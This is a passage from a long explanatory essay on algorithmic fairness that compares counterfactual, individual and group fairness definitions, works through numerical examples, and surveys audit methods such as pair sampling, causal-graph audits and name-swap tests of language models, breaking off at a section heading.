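| That belief, family income and the school attended | 75 | Admitted |

Each row is a possible meaning of "if the applicant had been in group 1". Philosophers often evaluate such statements by looking at the possible world most similar to the actual one, but similarity is vague. Kasirzadeh and Smart use the well-known example of President Nixon and the nuclear button. Many people believe that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, yet a world in which the button failed would be far more similar to the real one. A causal model gives a definite answer, but modellers can reasonably write different models, and Kasirzadeh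 and Smart see no neutral way to choose between them.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that the main theories of race fit badly with counterfactual fairness. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social position created by history and power, they doubt that one can vary it separately from the struggle against injustice that gives the concept its purpose. That leaves race as a biological attribute, a view they consider scientifically outdated and potentially harmful. Their argument about social positions is the least convincing, since historians and novelists often ask how someone's life would have gone in a different social position. They offer ten groups of questions for developers to answer before using counterfactuals, rather than proposing a ban. The questions include whom the developers consulted about what race is and why they kept the rest of the person fixed.

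Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. One is to change only perceived race, as in experiments that vary the names on job applications. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, because plausible causal chains from race to outcomes allow people to claim that unfairness is real. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people do not agree on how to perceive race either, so the appeal to perception also needs a theory of race.

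Silva returned to the subject in 2024 and called one version of the objection a "zombie". In that version, race has many aspects and no single intervention controls all of them, so no aspect of race can meaningfully be a cause. Silva is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. An employer who rejects the same CV under a different name has responded to the name, whatever the correct theory of race is. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann claim that some supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is, and an experiment with names does not test that claim.

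Such experiments also do not provide all the evidence that counterfactual fairness requires. They change what an employer perceives on one day, which corresponds to the first row of the table. The law school study needed an estimate of how race affects a student's grades and exam results. That effect builds up over a childhood and corresponds more closely to the last row. Researchers cannot randomly assign childhoods, so they have to estimate this effect from separate studies of schools, income and neighbourhoods, together with assumptions about how they combine.

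Modellers can avoid some of the dispute by putting specific causes in the graph. "The name on the application" and "the school attended" are clearer than "race", and critics can challenge each arrow separately. Kilbertus and colleagues recommended something similar in 2017 when they distinguished race and sex from proxies such as names and the languages people speak at home. But a list of specific causes covers only the forms of discrimination that the modellers thought to include.

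## Whether these definitions lead back to group parity

Group parity needs neither a similarity metric nor a causal model. An organisation can check statistical parity from its records of each person's group and decision, without first settling what race is or how much a bad school lowers a student's marks. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, calls statistical parity easy, and straightforward to justify when decision-makers treat gaps between groups as a rough measure of structural discrimination. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) notes that organisations already use it, particularly in human resources.

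Comparing groups also reveals harm that nobody could detect from a single case. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications from each of two equally qualified groups. It approves 50 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second, because its staff read some of the second group's files less generously. The second group loses 500 loans, but the lender refused 5,500 of its members and would have refused 5,000 of them anyway, so no refused applicant can show that they are one of the 500. Comparing two similar applicants might not help either, because the Lipschitz condition may allow their probabilities of approval to differ by 5 percentage points. The groups' approval rates do reveal the loss, since chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large in so many applications.

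A gap between groups does not show what caused it. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) cites a 1987 case about Georgia's death penalty, in which the US Supreme Court held that a racial disparity was not enough to prove discrimination. The court required evidence that race had played a part in the decision.

If individual or counterfactual fairness always produced equal rates across groups, an organisation could skip the metric or the causal model and just compare rates. It would also have to accept the results that critics of statistical parity object to, such as the university turning away more than half of the capable applicants in group 1.

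### How large a gap individual fairness allows

Individual fairness limits the difference between any two people's chances, but many small differences can all favour the same group. Dwork and colleagues prove how far they can add up. Imagine each group as a pile of earth, spread out according to where the similarity metric places its members. The earthmover distance between groups S and T is the least work it takes to reshape one pile into the other:

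EM(S, T) = the smallest possible value of Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y).

Here h(x, y) is the share of group S that moves from x's position to y's, and d(x, y) is the distance between them. After all the moves, S must have the same distribution as T.

The theorem assumes that the metric obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two people is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. It measures differences in treatment by total variation. Under these conditions, no rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition can make the groups' approval rates differ by more than the earthmover distance. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some such rule reaches this limit.

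Suppose a bank sorts applicants into a low and a high credit band, and the metric sets the distance between two applicants at 0 if they are in the same band and 0.5 if they are not. In the first group, 60 percent of applicants are in the low band, and in the second group 20 percent are. Matching the first group to the second requires moving 40 percent of its members from the low band to the high one. The distance between the groups is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so their approval rates may differ by at most 20 percentage points.

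| Distance between bands | A fair rule with the largest gap (chances in low and high band) | Approval rate, first group | Approval rate, second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 0% and 50% | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 1 | 0% and 100% | 40% | 80% | 40 points |

The first half of the theorem can be proved by matching every member of the first group with a member of the second. Under the Lipschitz condition, the chances of two matched people differ by no more than the distance between them, so the average chances of the two groups differ by no more than the average distance within the matches. This holds for any matching, including the one with the smallest average distance, and that average is the earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues prove the second half with linear programming. The largest gap a fair rule can produce and the smallest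 average distance the earth must be moved are the optimal values of two dual linear programs, so they are equal. This half needs the limit of 1 on distances because no two chances can differ by more than 1. If the bands were 3 apart, the earthmover distance would be 1.2, but the gap still could not exceed 40 points.

At the invented university, whether individual fairness leads to group parity depends on the metric. If the metric compares raw scores, with 20 marks counting as a distance of 1, the groups' admission rates can differ by up to 33 percentage points under an individually fair rule. The fair rule with the fewest dropouts admits 18 percent of group 0 and 48 percent of group 1, a gap of 30 points. If the metric compares scores relative to the group average, the two groups have identical distributions, so the earthmover distance between them is 0 and every individually fair rule must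 satisfy statistical parity.

The log-ratio version of the condition is stricter, so the same upper limit applies, but fair rules may not be able to reach it. With the bank's bands 0.5 apart, the largest possible gap is about 10 points instead of 20. Dwork and colleagues left the exact formula for this version as an open question.

### Fair affirmative action

A bank that wants parity even though its metric puts the groups far apart has to give up part of the Lipschitz condition. In the example, people in the same band must have the same chance of approval, so the gap in approval rates is 40 percent of the difference between the two bands' chances. The gap can be zero only if everyone has the same chance. Dwork and colleagues reach the same result in their own example of loan advertisements.

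Their alternative, which they call fair affirmative action, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between groups. It has two steps.

1. Match each member of the first group with one or more members of the second, so that the matches cover the second group evenly and the total distance is as small as possible. Similar members of the first group must get similar matches.
2. Find the best fair rule for the second group alone, counting the vendor's losses from the first group as well. Each member of the first group then receives the average treatment of their matches.

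In the bank example, the first group's high-band members match with the second group's high band. The first group's low-band members match one-third with the second group's low band and two-thirds with its high band. Suppose the best rule for the second group gives its low band a 30 percent chance of a loan and its high band an 80 percent chance.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Low band | 63% | 30% |
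| High band | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate | 70% | 70% |

The rates are equal, and within each group the bands differ by no more than the 50-point limit. But two low-band applicants who are identical under the metric now have chances of 63 and 30 percent. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average breach of this kind cannot exceed the average distance between the applicants matched in the first step. In this example, both averages are 0.2.

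A simpler method would impose parity and drop every comparison between groups. The vendor could then fill the first group's quota with its weakest members and later cite their failures, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy. Matching by distance prevents this by tying the treatment of strong members of one group to that of strong members of the other.

Whether the low-band applicant with a 30 percent chance has a good complaint depends on how far one trusts the metric. Dwork and colleagues suggest that information about distances between groups may be less reliable than information about those within them. As an alternative, they describe changing the metric as little as needed to make the earthmover distance between the groups small. This fits the view that a raw metric misses potential that people could not develop because they had fewer resources. At the invented university, it would mean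 moving from raw scores towards relative ones.

### When counterfactual fairness implies parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2023) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity, and that a rule satisfying statistical parity is easy to turn into a counterfactually fair one.

In the first half of their argument, they assume that the background factors U are independent of the protected attribute. Under a counterfactually fair rule, every member of group 0 has the same chance of admission as they would have had in group 1, so group 0's admission rate would be the same if all its members had been in group 1. Since the background factors have the same distribution in both groups, that hypothetical rate is also group 1's actual rate, and the two groups must have equal rates. This is why the cutoff on U at the invented university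 admitted the same number from each group.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for an unconfounded model of the Berkeley case. In that model, a university with unequal overall admission rates is not counterfactually fair in the original sense. Someone who accepts applicants' choice of department as a legitimate reason for unequal rates would need to compare rates within departments, which cannot be done from the overall rates alone.

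The implication fails when something influences both the protected attribute and the decision. Suppose the attribute is disability, and a lender approves only people under 40. Changing whether someone has a disability would not change their age, so the rule is counterfactually fair. But older people are more likely to be disabled, so the lender approves a smaller share of disabled applicants. Silva points out that path-specific fairness has no simple connection to parity either. The graduate school that admitted 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women satisfied path-specific fairness once the choice of department counted as an acceptable path.

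Anthis and Veitch show that in some settings counterfactual fairness corresponds to a different group measure. They assume that the protected attribute and the true outcome do not affect each other, and that any link between them in the data comes from how people collected it.

| How the data link the attribute to the outcome | Example | Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in recording the outcome | Race affects whether police report a crime, but not who commits one | Statistical parity |
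| Selection that depends on the outcome | Richer people and ill people are both more likely to have lab tests | Equalized odds |
| Selection that depends on the inputs | A bank has data only on people who chose it, partly because of their finances and group | Calibration (a given prediction is equally reliable in each group) |

To see why the second row differs from the first, suppose that poorer people get lab tests only when they are clearly unwell, and that 30 percent of the poorer patients tested and 10 percent of the richer ones have a certain disease. A predictor uses a blood value that depends on the disease but not on wealth. In both groups, it flags 90 percent of patients with the disease and 10 percent of those without it. Changing a patient's wealth would not change their result, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. It also satisfies equalized odds. But it fails statistical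 parity, because it flags 34 percent of the poorer patients and 18 percent of the richer ones.

### Why parity does not imply counterfactual fairness

The second half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument starts with any rule that satisfies parity. They treat the rule's output as the person's background factor and define a new predictor that returns it. Changing the person's group does not change the background factor, so the prediction stays the same.

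Under this construction, the university's method of picking group 1 by score and group 0 at random counts as counterfactually fair, because each applicant has a hidden quality, "gets a place", which they would have kept in the other group. The method is not counterfactually fair in the original causal model, where being in group 0 lowers everyone's score by 10 marks. An applicant from group 0 who scored 45 has a 33 percent chance of a place, but would have scored 55 in group 1 and had no chance.

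Silva says the mistake is to treat a mathematical construct as a real cause. A number calculated from someone's record does not show what their record would have been in another group. Silva considers a rule that uses only how far people are above or below their group's average. This rule can satisfy parity perfectly, but whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the scores a person would have in each group, which cannot be determined from any data.

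The next table applies this to the university's cutoff of 4.4 marks above the group average. The admission rate is 33 percent for both groups in every row.

| Correlation between a person's scores in the two groups | Share of admitted applicants who would also have got in as members of the other group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0 | 33% |
| −1 | 0% |

The first and last rows are the two models from the previous section that fit the same data. Researchers often rule out the middle rows by assumption. Zhou and colleagues, for example, assume that a person's record and group exactly determine the background factors, and call this assumption very common in the fairness literature. Each person's counterfactual score is then certain once the model is known. But the first and last rows both satisfy this assumption, so parity would still not guarantee counterfactual fairness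 without a further assumption about which model is right.

Anthis and Veitch's equivalences hold in both directions, but they exclude cases in which causal effects happen to cancel exactly. Silva observes that reaching parity by subtracting group averages is like creating such a cancellation deliberately. Anthis and Veitch's result therefore doesn't seem to show that a university is counterfactually fair if it sets separate cutoffs to equalise its rates.

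Rosenblatt and Witter also argue from an experiment on the law school data, in which they compared the predictors of Kusner and colleagues with two simple methods that rescale predictions within each combination of race and sex. One method takes a student's percentile within their own group and assigns the prediction at that percentile among all students. Its error was 0.921, and the other method's was 0.919. Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 predictor, which uses an estimate of each student's knowledge, had an error of 0.936, and a model without fairness constraints had 0.881. Their Level 3 predictor had a lower error than either simple method, at 0.908, but its predictions clearly differed between groups.

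The simple methods also rank students within each group in the same order as the unconstrained model. The causal predictors greatly changed the order of 40 randomly chosen Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter think people will more readily trust a method that preserves the order. Silva replies that the law school data are noisy, so even an ordinary regression ranks students quite differently from their actual grades. Silva also objects that Rosenblatt and Witter's version of Level 1 uses every feature except race and sex. That is fairness through unawareness, whereas the original Level 1 excludes everything that race and sex affect.

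Silva is right about the main dispute. Rosenblatt and Witter say they have only a predictor and can build a causal model of their choice, and with that freedom anybody can make almost any rule look fair. This is a good reason to distrust causal models that nobody has defended, but it does not make the two definitions equivalent. Rosenblatt and Witter's proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity still matters in practice. An organisation that adopts the original definition and assumes, as most published models do, that nothing else influences race or sex has committed itself to statistical parity and should be ready to defend the consequences. Even after Silva's reply, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) presents the equivalence as an established result and rejects counterfactual fairness partly on that basis.

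### Policies that everyone would want to change

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that several causal definitions of fairness almost always lead to policies that every stakeholder with preferences of a certain kind would want to replace with the same alternative. In their example of college admissions, the stakeholders want more graduates and, to varying degrees, more students from a disadvantaged group, and the alternative would provide more of both.

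The theorem has two main assumptions. Stakeholders must agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting, though they may disagree about the importance of diversity. The value of admitting an applicant must also vary smoothly, without large clusters of people at exactly the same value. The conclusion then holds for "almost every" population, which means that exceptions exist but are as unlikely as a dart hitting the exact centre of a board.

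In the proof, a policy that these stakeholders could not all improve on must have a cutoff for each group, because otherwise the college could swap a weaker applicant for a stronger one from the same group. With two groups, the number of places fixes one cutoff once the other is chosen. Suppose the college also wants the two groups to have equal admission rates among people who would graduate if admitted, and equal rates among those who would not. The first requirement fixes the remaining cutoff, and the second then holds only by coincidence.

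Nilforoshan and colleagues note that the argument does not require the definitions to be causal, and they prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds. With two groups, statistical parity adds only one requirement, so a pair of cutoffs can satisfy it.

Counterfactual fairness can have a more extreme result, forcing a college to admit applicants by lottery. Suppose a fair rule uses only the recorded group and test score. The applicants with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average over all the scores they might have had in the other group. None of those scores can carry a higher chance, so all must carry the same one. If every score is possible in the other group, the same reasoning extends to everybody, and all applicants must have the same chance. If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race does not affect age, it may give different chances to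 people of different ages but must still ignore their test scores.

The researchers illustrated this with 100,000 simulated applicants, a third of them from the disadvantaged group, competing for 50,000 places. Race affected educational opportunities, which affected college preparation and test scores. Counterfactual fairness required the college to give every applicant a 50 percent chance of admission. So did a path-specific version that blocked only the influence of race through opportunities and test scores. For each definition they tested, another policy both produced more graduates and admitted more people from the disadvantaged group.

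At the invented university, a lottery would produce far fewer graduates than choosing the top applicants from each group. The lottery would admit about 330 people from each group, and about 330 of the 659 admitted would graduate. Choosing the top 340 applicants from group 0 and the top 319 from group 1 would produce 628 graduates, though it would admit more people from group 0.

But the university does not need a lottery if belonging to group 0 lowers everybody's score by exactly 10 marks. The cutoffs of 64.4 and 74.4 are then counterfactually fair, and no other policy would both produce more graduates and give group 0 more places. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect constant effects to be rare in practice, which is probably true of real test scores. Constant effects are common in published causal models, however, because many modellers use simple additive equations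 that imply them. If a modeller replaces that assumption with a more realistic one, a lottery may be the only fair rule left.

### Replies to the cost argument

Silva replies that nobody should expect counterfactual fairness alone to produce an optimal allocation. Counterfactual fairness selects the information that a predictor may use, and a college can then combine the predictions with other aims, such as a minimum number of students from a certain background. This description fits the original method, which predicted first-year grades. The reply offers less to an applicant who wants the decision itself to be counterfactually fair, because the college's other rules can make the decision unfair even if the prediction is fair. Silva admits that the original paper used "decision" and "prediction" loosely.

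Silva also questions treating the expected number of graduates as fixed. A college could let struggling students transfer to a more suitable programme, and governments or charities could share the risk of lending to people who face prejudice. These measures would make it less risky to admit or lend to people with worse odds, though they require money and cooperation that an admissions office may not have.

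Anthis and Veitch argue that fairness doesn't have to reduce accuracy. They prove that if the protected attribute and the outcome are linked only through how people were selected into the dataset, the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate one in a population without that selection. When the selection depends on the outcome, the outcome must also be equally common in the populations with and without the selection. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes in recording outcomes, and it doesn't apply to the admissions simulation, where disadvantaged applicants really are less likely to graduate because they had fewer opportunities.

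A stakeholder can also reject the theorem's premise that policies should be judged only by who gets in and who graduates. Someone who thinks it wrong for race to affect admission, whatever the results, might prefer the lottery. The theorem is no reason for them to change their mind, though it does show what they would give up by following their principle.

Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend putting preferences such as diversity directly into the objective, then choosing the policy with the best expected results. In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) propose a test of whether the objective itself is fair. They first ask which features would be legitimate grounds for a decision if the decision-maker could see them. By their test, the objective is unfair if also knowing the protected attribute would still help the decision-maker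 achieve it.

In their example, an employer wants to maximise the quality of an employee's work multiplied by the hours worked. Parental leave reduces hours, so the employer gains by guessing from applications who will take it. Counterfactual fairness allows this, because leave comes after the application and cannot have caused anything in it. Jørgensen and colleagues instead replace hours worked with

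hours worked − average hours of people with the same leave status.

Once the employer knows the quality of someone's work, guessing whether they will take leave no longer helps. Somebody still has to decide that quality is a legitimate ground and that hours lost to leave are not. Deciding whether department choice is a resolving variable takes the same kind of judgment.

### Disagreements about where inequality comes from

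Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. They seem to conflict because people often pair them with different assumptions about why groups differ. Someone who favours individual fairness may compare raw test scores, which makes sense if the differences result from applicants' own choices. Someone who favours statistical parity may believe that unjust conditions caused the differences. But someone who believes this could also build it into the similarity metric used for individual fairness. If unjust conditions lowered one group's SAT scores by 100 points, the metric can treat a 1500 from that group as equal to a 1600 from the other.

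The earthmover distance supports this argument numerically. The first and last rows below apply Binns's pairings to the invented university, and the middle row adds a mixed case.

| Assumed source of the 10-mark gap | Similarity metric | Largest gap in admission rates under a fair rule | Corresponding group measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' own choices | Raw scores | 33 points | Calibration |
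| Half choices, half unjust conditions | Scores with 5 marks added in group 0 | 17 points | A limit on the gap instead of full parity |
| Unjust conditions | Scores relative to the group average | 0 points | Statistical parity |

Binns applies the same reasoning to a bank whose records show that men repay more reliably than women. The bank discovers that its clerks have been more lenient with men about deadlines. It could adjust the women's repayment records before comparing individuals, or adjust the data to equalise approval rates. Under either method, a man could complain that he lost a loan to a less qualified woman. Binns thinks the complaint succeeds only if he can dispute the finding about the clerks.

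Some people prefer individual fairness because they want to be judged as individuals. Binns replies that a model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so even an individually fair model bases each person's result on generalisations from similar people. A decision-maker who finds this unacceptable has a reason not to use a model.

The argument explains many disputes, including the one between Nina and Paul, who both scored 65 but belong to different groups. It explains less when people agree on the source of the inequality. Suppose everyone at the university accepts that bad schools caused the whole gap. Statistical parity would still allow the university to choose group 0's students at random. A metric based on relative scores would forbid this, because the best and worst applicants in group 0 differ from their counterparts in group 1 only in raw marks and should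 have the same chances as them. The relative-score metric guarantees parity, so Binns's pairing holds in that direction, but the university could satisfy parity without picking the right people.

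## What an auditor can verify under each definition

An auditor has to separate the question of whether a system obeys a fairness rule as specified from the question of whether the specification is right. For example, an auditor could confirm that every applicant's chance of a place at the invented university respects the raw-score metric. Nina could accept this finding and still object that the university should have used relative scores.

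An auditor can often use calculation and sampling to check whether a system obeys its specification. The auditor can also query the system, submitting one record and reading the answer, but no number of queries will show whether the specification is right, because that depends on the moral and causal judgments behind it. The definitions also differ in what an auditor needs before starting.

| Definition | Queries | Personal data | Metric or causal model | Model internals | What stays unverified |
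|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | One per person, or many if only final decisions are visible | Whatever the metric compares | Similarity metric | No | Pairs outside the sample, and whether the metric is right |
| Counterfactual fairness | Each real record and its counterfactual versions | Features and protected attribute | Causal model | No | Whether the causal model is right |
| Procedural fairness: accepted inputs | None, if the auditor can read the code | Protected attribute, to look for proxies | Neither | List of inputs | Proxies, and how the model uses its inputs |
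| Procedural fairness: consistent reasoning | Many per person | Features and protected attribute | Similarity metric | Only for some attribution methods | Whether the attributions capture the reasoning, and whether the metric is right |
| Statistical parity | One per person in the sample | Protected attribute | Neither | No | Whether the right people got the favourable decisions |
| Equal opportunity | One per person in the sample | Protected attribute and true outcome | Neither | No | Outcomes of people who were never given a chance |

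### Sampling pairs of applicants

A lender with 1,000 applicants has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of applicants. If the system reports each applicant's chance of getting a loan and the metric is a formula, an auditor can check every pair with 1,000 queries, and a laptop can make the comparisons in seconds.

The check becomes expensive when the distances come from human judges. At ten seconds per pair, a panel would need nearly 1,400 hours to judge them all, so the auditor has to draw a sample. Suppose that 0.1 percent of the pairs, or about 500, violate the Lipschitz condition. The chance that 3,000 randomly drawn pairs include none of them is

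(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05.

An auditor who finds no violation in 3,000 pairs can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.1 percent of all pairs are violations. Among 1,000 applicants, that could still mean almost 500 pairs, which would involve nearly every applicant if nobody appears in two of them.

The sample's chance of revealing a problem depends on how many comparisons the problem affects.

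| Problem | Pairs in violation | Chance that 3,000 random pairs miss it entirely |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant's treatment is wrong compared with everyone else's | 999 | 0.2% |
| Scattered violations in 0.1% of pairs | about 500 | 5% |
| One applicant does worse than ten near-identical applicants | 10 | 94% |
| Two similar applicants get very different treatment | 1 | 99.4% |

Ordinary complaints probably look most like the last two rows, because people tend to compare themselves with the few others who resemble them. An auditor would like to examine these close pairs first, but can't identify them without the metric. Straight-line distance between records can suggest candidates, but it would miss people whose similarity doesn't show in the raw records, such as a minority's best science students and the majority's best finance students in Dwork and colleagues' example.

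No sample can certify every pair. To have a 95 percent chance of including one particular pair, the panel would have to judge 95 percent of all pairs, or about 474,500. The auditor can't calculate the distances for unjudged pairs from the judged ones, because Kim and colleagues allow the metric to be any symmetric function. If the metric also obeys the triangle inequality, each judgment narrows the range of possible distances for other pairs, and Ilvento's method uses this to ask fewer questions.

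An auditor who sees only final decisions will also struggle to check the Lipschitz condition. The condition limits how much similar applicants' chances of approval can differ, and one refusal reveals very little about an applicant's chance. Estimating a single applicant's chance to within 5 percentage points can take about 385 repeated draws, and few lenders would run the same application that many times.

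### A guarantee for large sets of pairs

A sample can support Kim and colleagues' weaker guarantee, metric multifairness, which limits only the average gap in treatment within each set of pairs in a chosen collection. Every set must make up at least a share γ of the pairs from which the sample comes, so that enough of its members turn up. The number of judged pairs then grows in proportion to

log(|C| / δ) / (γτ²),

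where |C| is the number of sets, δ is the accepted chance of failure and τ is the allowance for error.

With a million sets, a 5 percent chance of failure, a minimum share of 10 percent, an allowance of 0.1 and predictions from −1 to 1, the formula gives about 17,000 judged pairs, leaving out constants and smaller factors. A trillion sets would need about 31,000, less than twice as many. Including smaller sets increases the number much more, since lowering the minimum share from 10 to 1 percent multiplies it by ten. Halving the allowance multiplies it by four.

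Kim and colleagues expect the judgments to come from a regulator or a similar body. That body can choose which pairs the panel judges, so it can include more pairs from the small groups it wants to protect. Panel members may make mistakes, as long as their answers are right on average.

The theorem concerns training, but an auditor can use the same kind of sample. For each set, the auditor subtracts the average distance from the average gap in treatment and checks whether the result exceeds the allowance. Kim and colleagues' training algorithm makes this check at every step and corrects the model whenever it finds a violation. It can also correct the predictions of a finished model without the original training data, which would help a company that has failed an audit. Computing time is a separate limit because the algorithm must, in general, go through all the sets.

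A model that passes can still treat some individuals unfairly. Suppose a set consists mostly of similar pairs, with an average distance of 0.02, and the allowance is 0.03. The average gap in treatment is then at most 0.05, so no more than half of the pairs can have a gap above 0.1, and no more than a tenth can have a gap above 0.5. But a gap of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale, and the guarantee doesn't show which pairs have one.

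### Auditing under many causal graphs

Valério and colleagues, whose paper appeared in January 2026, check counterfactual fairness under many causal graphs instead of one. Their audit has four steps.

1. Draw many random samples, with replacement, from the training data.
2. For each sample, search for causal graphs that fit, leaving out any that the auditor has ruled out in advance. Where the data can't settle the direction of an arrow, keep both versions.
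3. Fit equations to every graph and use them to calculate each person's record with the other value of the protected attribute.
4. Run the classifier on these records and count how many of its predictions switch.

The auditor then reports the average switch rate and how much it varies between graphs. The auditor needs only the classifier's outputs, so its internals can stay secret.

Valério and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with a protected attribute and two other features. The table gives the share of negative predictions that became positive when they changed the attribute from 0 to 1. The classifier and the data are the same in every row.

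| What the auditor assumes | Average switch rate | Range across graphs (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 0–68% |
| The features cannot cause the protected attribute | 60% | 50–71% |
| The attribute has no direct effect on the first feature | 0.3% | 0–5% |
| The attribute has no direct effect on the second feature | 19% | 0–64% |

The first row shows that the data alone can't answer the question. The second and third rows both look conclusive but contradict each other. If a company persuaded its auditor to rule out one arrow, it would pass with a narrow range around zero, so a reader of the audit should look at the assumptions before the result.

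Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending without using race. They assumed that race, age and sex do not cause one another and that no other feature causes them. Depending on the classifier, 27 to 42 percent of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction if they had been African American, as would 28 to 39 percent of the African American defendants predicted to reoffend if they had been white. If the assumptions hold, this is strong evidence against fairness through unawareness.

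On the Adult income data, the audit without assumptions suggested no discrimination, but with great uncertainty. When the researchers assumed that age, sex, race and native country come before education, occupation and the other variables, the audit found with high confidence that women were treated unfairly. That ordering is hard to dispute, because getting a job does not change someone's country of birth.

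The ranges can make the results look more certain than they are, because they cover disagreement between graphs but not chance differences in which defendants ended up in the test set. For one COMPAS classifier, every graph gave a switch rate of 28.8 percent, so the range had no width. With 1,230 people in the test set, chance adds an error of at least 2.5 percentage points in either direction.

The search also assumes that the data include every common cause of any two features and that nothing has distorted who appears in them. Police decide whom to arrest, so the COMPAS records probably violate the second assumption. Valério and colleagues also used linear equations throughout. Even if the graph is correct, no one can test how a person's score in one group relates to the score the same person would have in another.

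### Swapping names and words

Many audits avoid the causal model by changing only a name or a word. Social scientists have long done this with job applications, sending employers pairs of similar CVs with different names and counting the replies. In a 2004 American experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs. Those with names common among white Americans received about 50 percent more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the result.

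A name-swap test measures how a model responds to a signal of race or sex, but not how race or sex influences the rest of the CV. Ceragioli and Primiero point out that if counterfactuals ignored these influences, counterfactual fairness would be indistinguishable from individual fairness. A name swap is in effect a test of individual fairness, with a metric that sets the distance between two applications to 0 when they differ only in the name.

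An auditor who uses a swap to test for counterfactual fairness can therefore err in either direction. Under the causal model for the university, the single cutoff at 70 is counterfactually unfair but passes the swap. Under the one for the car insurer, the premium of X − A is counterfactually fair but fails, because changing only a driver's recorded race changes the premium.

A failed name swap is still a serious finding. US employment law forbids treating applicants less favourably because of a protected characteristic, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains, and an employer who prefers one of two CVs that differ only in the name will struggle to give another reason for the preference. The test is also inexpensive, needs no data on real applicants and works even if the system's owner discloses nothing about it.

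Language models are easy to test in this way because their input is text. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called CAFFE. The tester specifies the purpose of the prompts, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and the minimum similarity required between answers. CAFFE draws on 1,508 entries about stereotypes, each with a topic and two groups, and uses GPT-4o mini to write pairs of prompts that differ only in the group. The tester submits both prompts, and the software scores the similarity of the two answers. A score below the minimum counts as a failure.

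Parziale and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 in their example and 0.9 in their main experiments. They ran 10,858 pairs of prompts on three older, fairly small models and compared several ways of scoring similarity. One was latent semantic analysis, which relies on which words tend to occur together. Another used BERT, a neural network for language, to convert the answers into numerical representations, which were then compared.

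| Model | Failures with latent semantic analysis | Failures with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.1% | at most 6.3% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 92.6% | below 10% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 88.5% | below 10% |

The answers are the same in both columns, so a tester can make GPT-4o mini look mostly fair or mostly unfair by choosing the similarity score. Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it detected the most failures, but they had no independent judgment of which answers were unfair, so the extra failures could be false alarms. The threshold matters about as much. In GPT-4o mini's question answering, 71 percent of pairs failed at a threshold of 0.9, but the median similarity was 0.825, so most pairs would have passed at 0.8.

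Some of the prompts also deserve different answers. One pair is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men and of straight men. An informed answer about gay men might mention homophobia, and giving the same answer about straight men would be a mistake. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that differing answers can both be appropriate and leave the final judgment to a human tester.

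A language model can also word its answer differently when it gets the same prompt twice, so the failure rates would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for identical prompts. For tasks that end in a decision, an auditor can compare the decisions instead of the wording. GPT-4o mini failed 98.7 percent of the tests in which it had to detect toxic language, which seems too high to be a rate of unfair verdicts. Counting how often "toxic" changed to "not toxic" would have removed the need for both the similarity score and the threshold.

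### Lists of inputs and hidden proxies

Procedural fairness in its simplest form requires that a system use only inputs people accept. An auditor who can read the university's code can quickly check whether it uses postcodes. An auditor without the code can change the postcode on some applications and see whether the results change. If any result changes, the system uses postcodes, but even if a thousand results stay the same, it might still use them for other applicants. The developer's documentation may not help. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) disregards such documents because an outside auditor can't verify them.

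Proxies are much harder to check than the list of permitted inputs. Legal 500 gives graduation year, continuous employment, and speech and facial patterns in a video interview as examples from hiring. Each may carry information about age, sex, disability or race, and many also carry information relevant to the job. An auditor with data on protected attributes can train a second model to predict them from the permitted inputs. If the predictions are accurate, the inputs contain that information, but this doesn't show that the system under audit uses it. For a language model that reads whole CVs, the list has only one item, "the CV", and an auditor learns almost nothing by checking it.

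A low attribution on a protected attribute does not show that a model is fair. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* cites an experiment in which researchers lowered that attribution and the model was still unfair.

### Group audits with few queries

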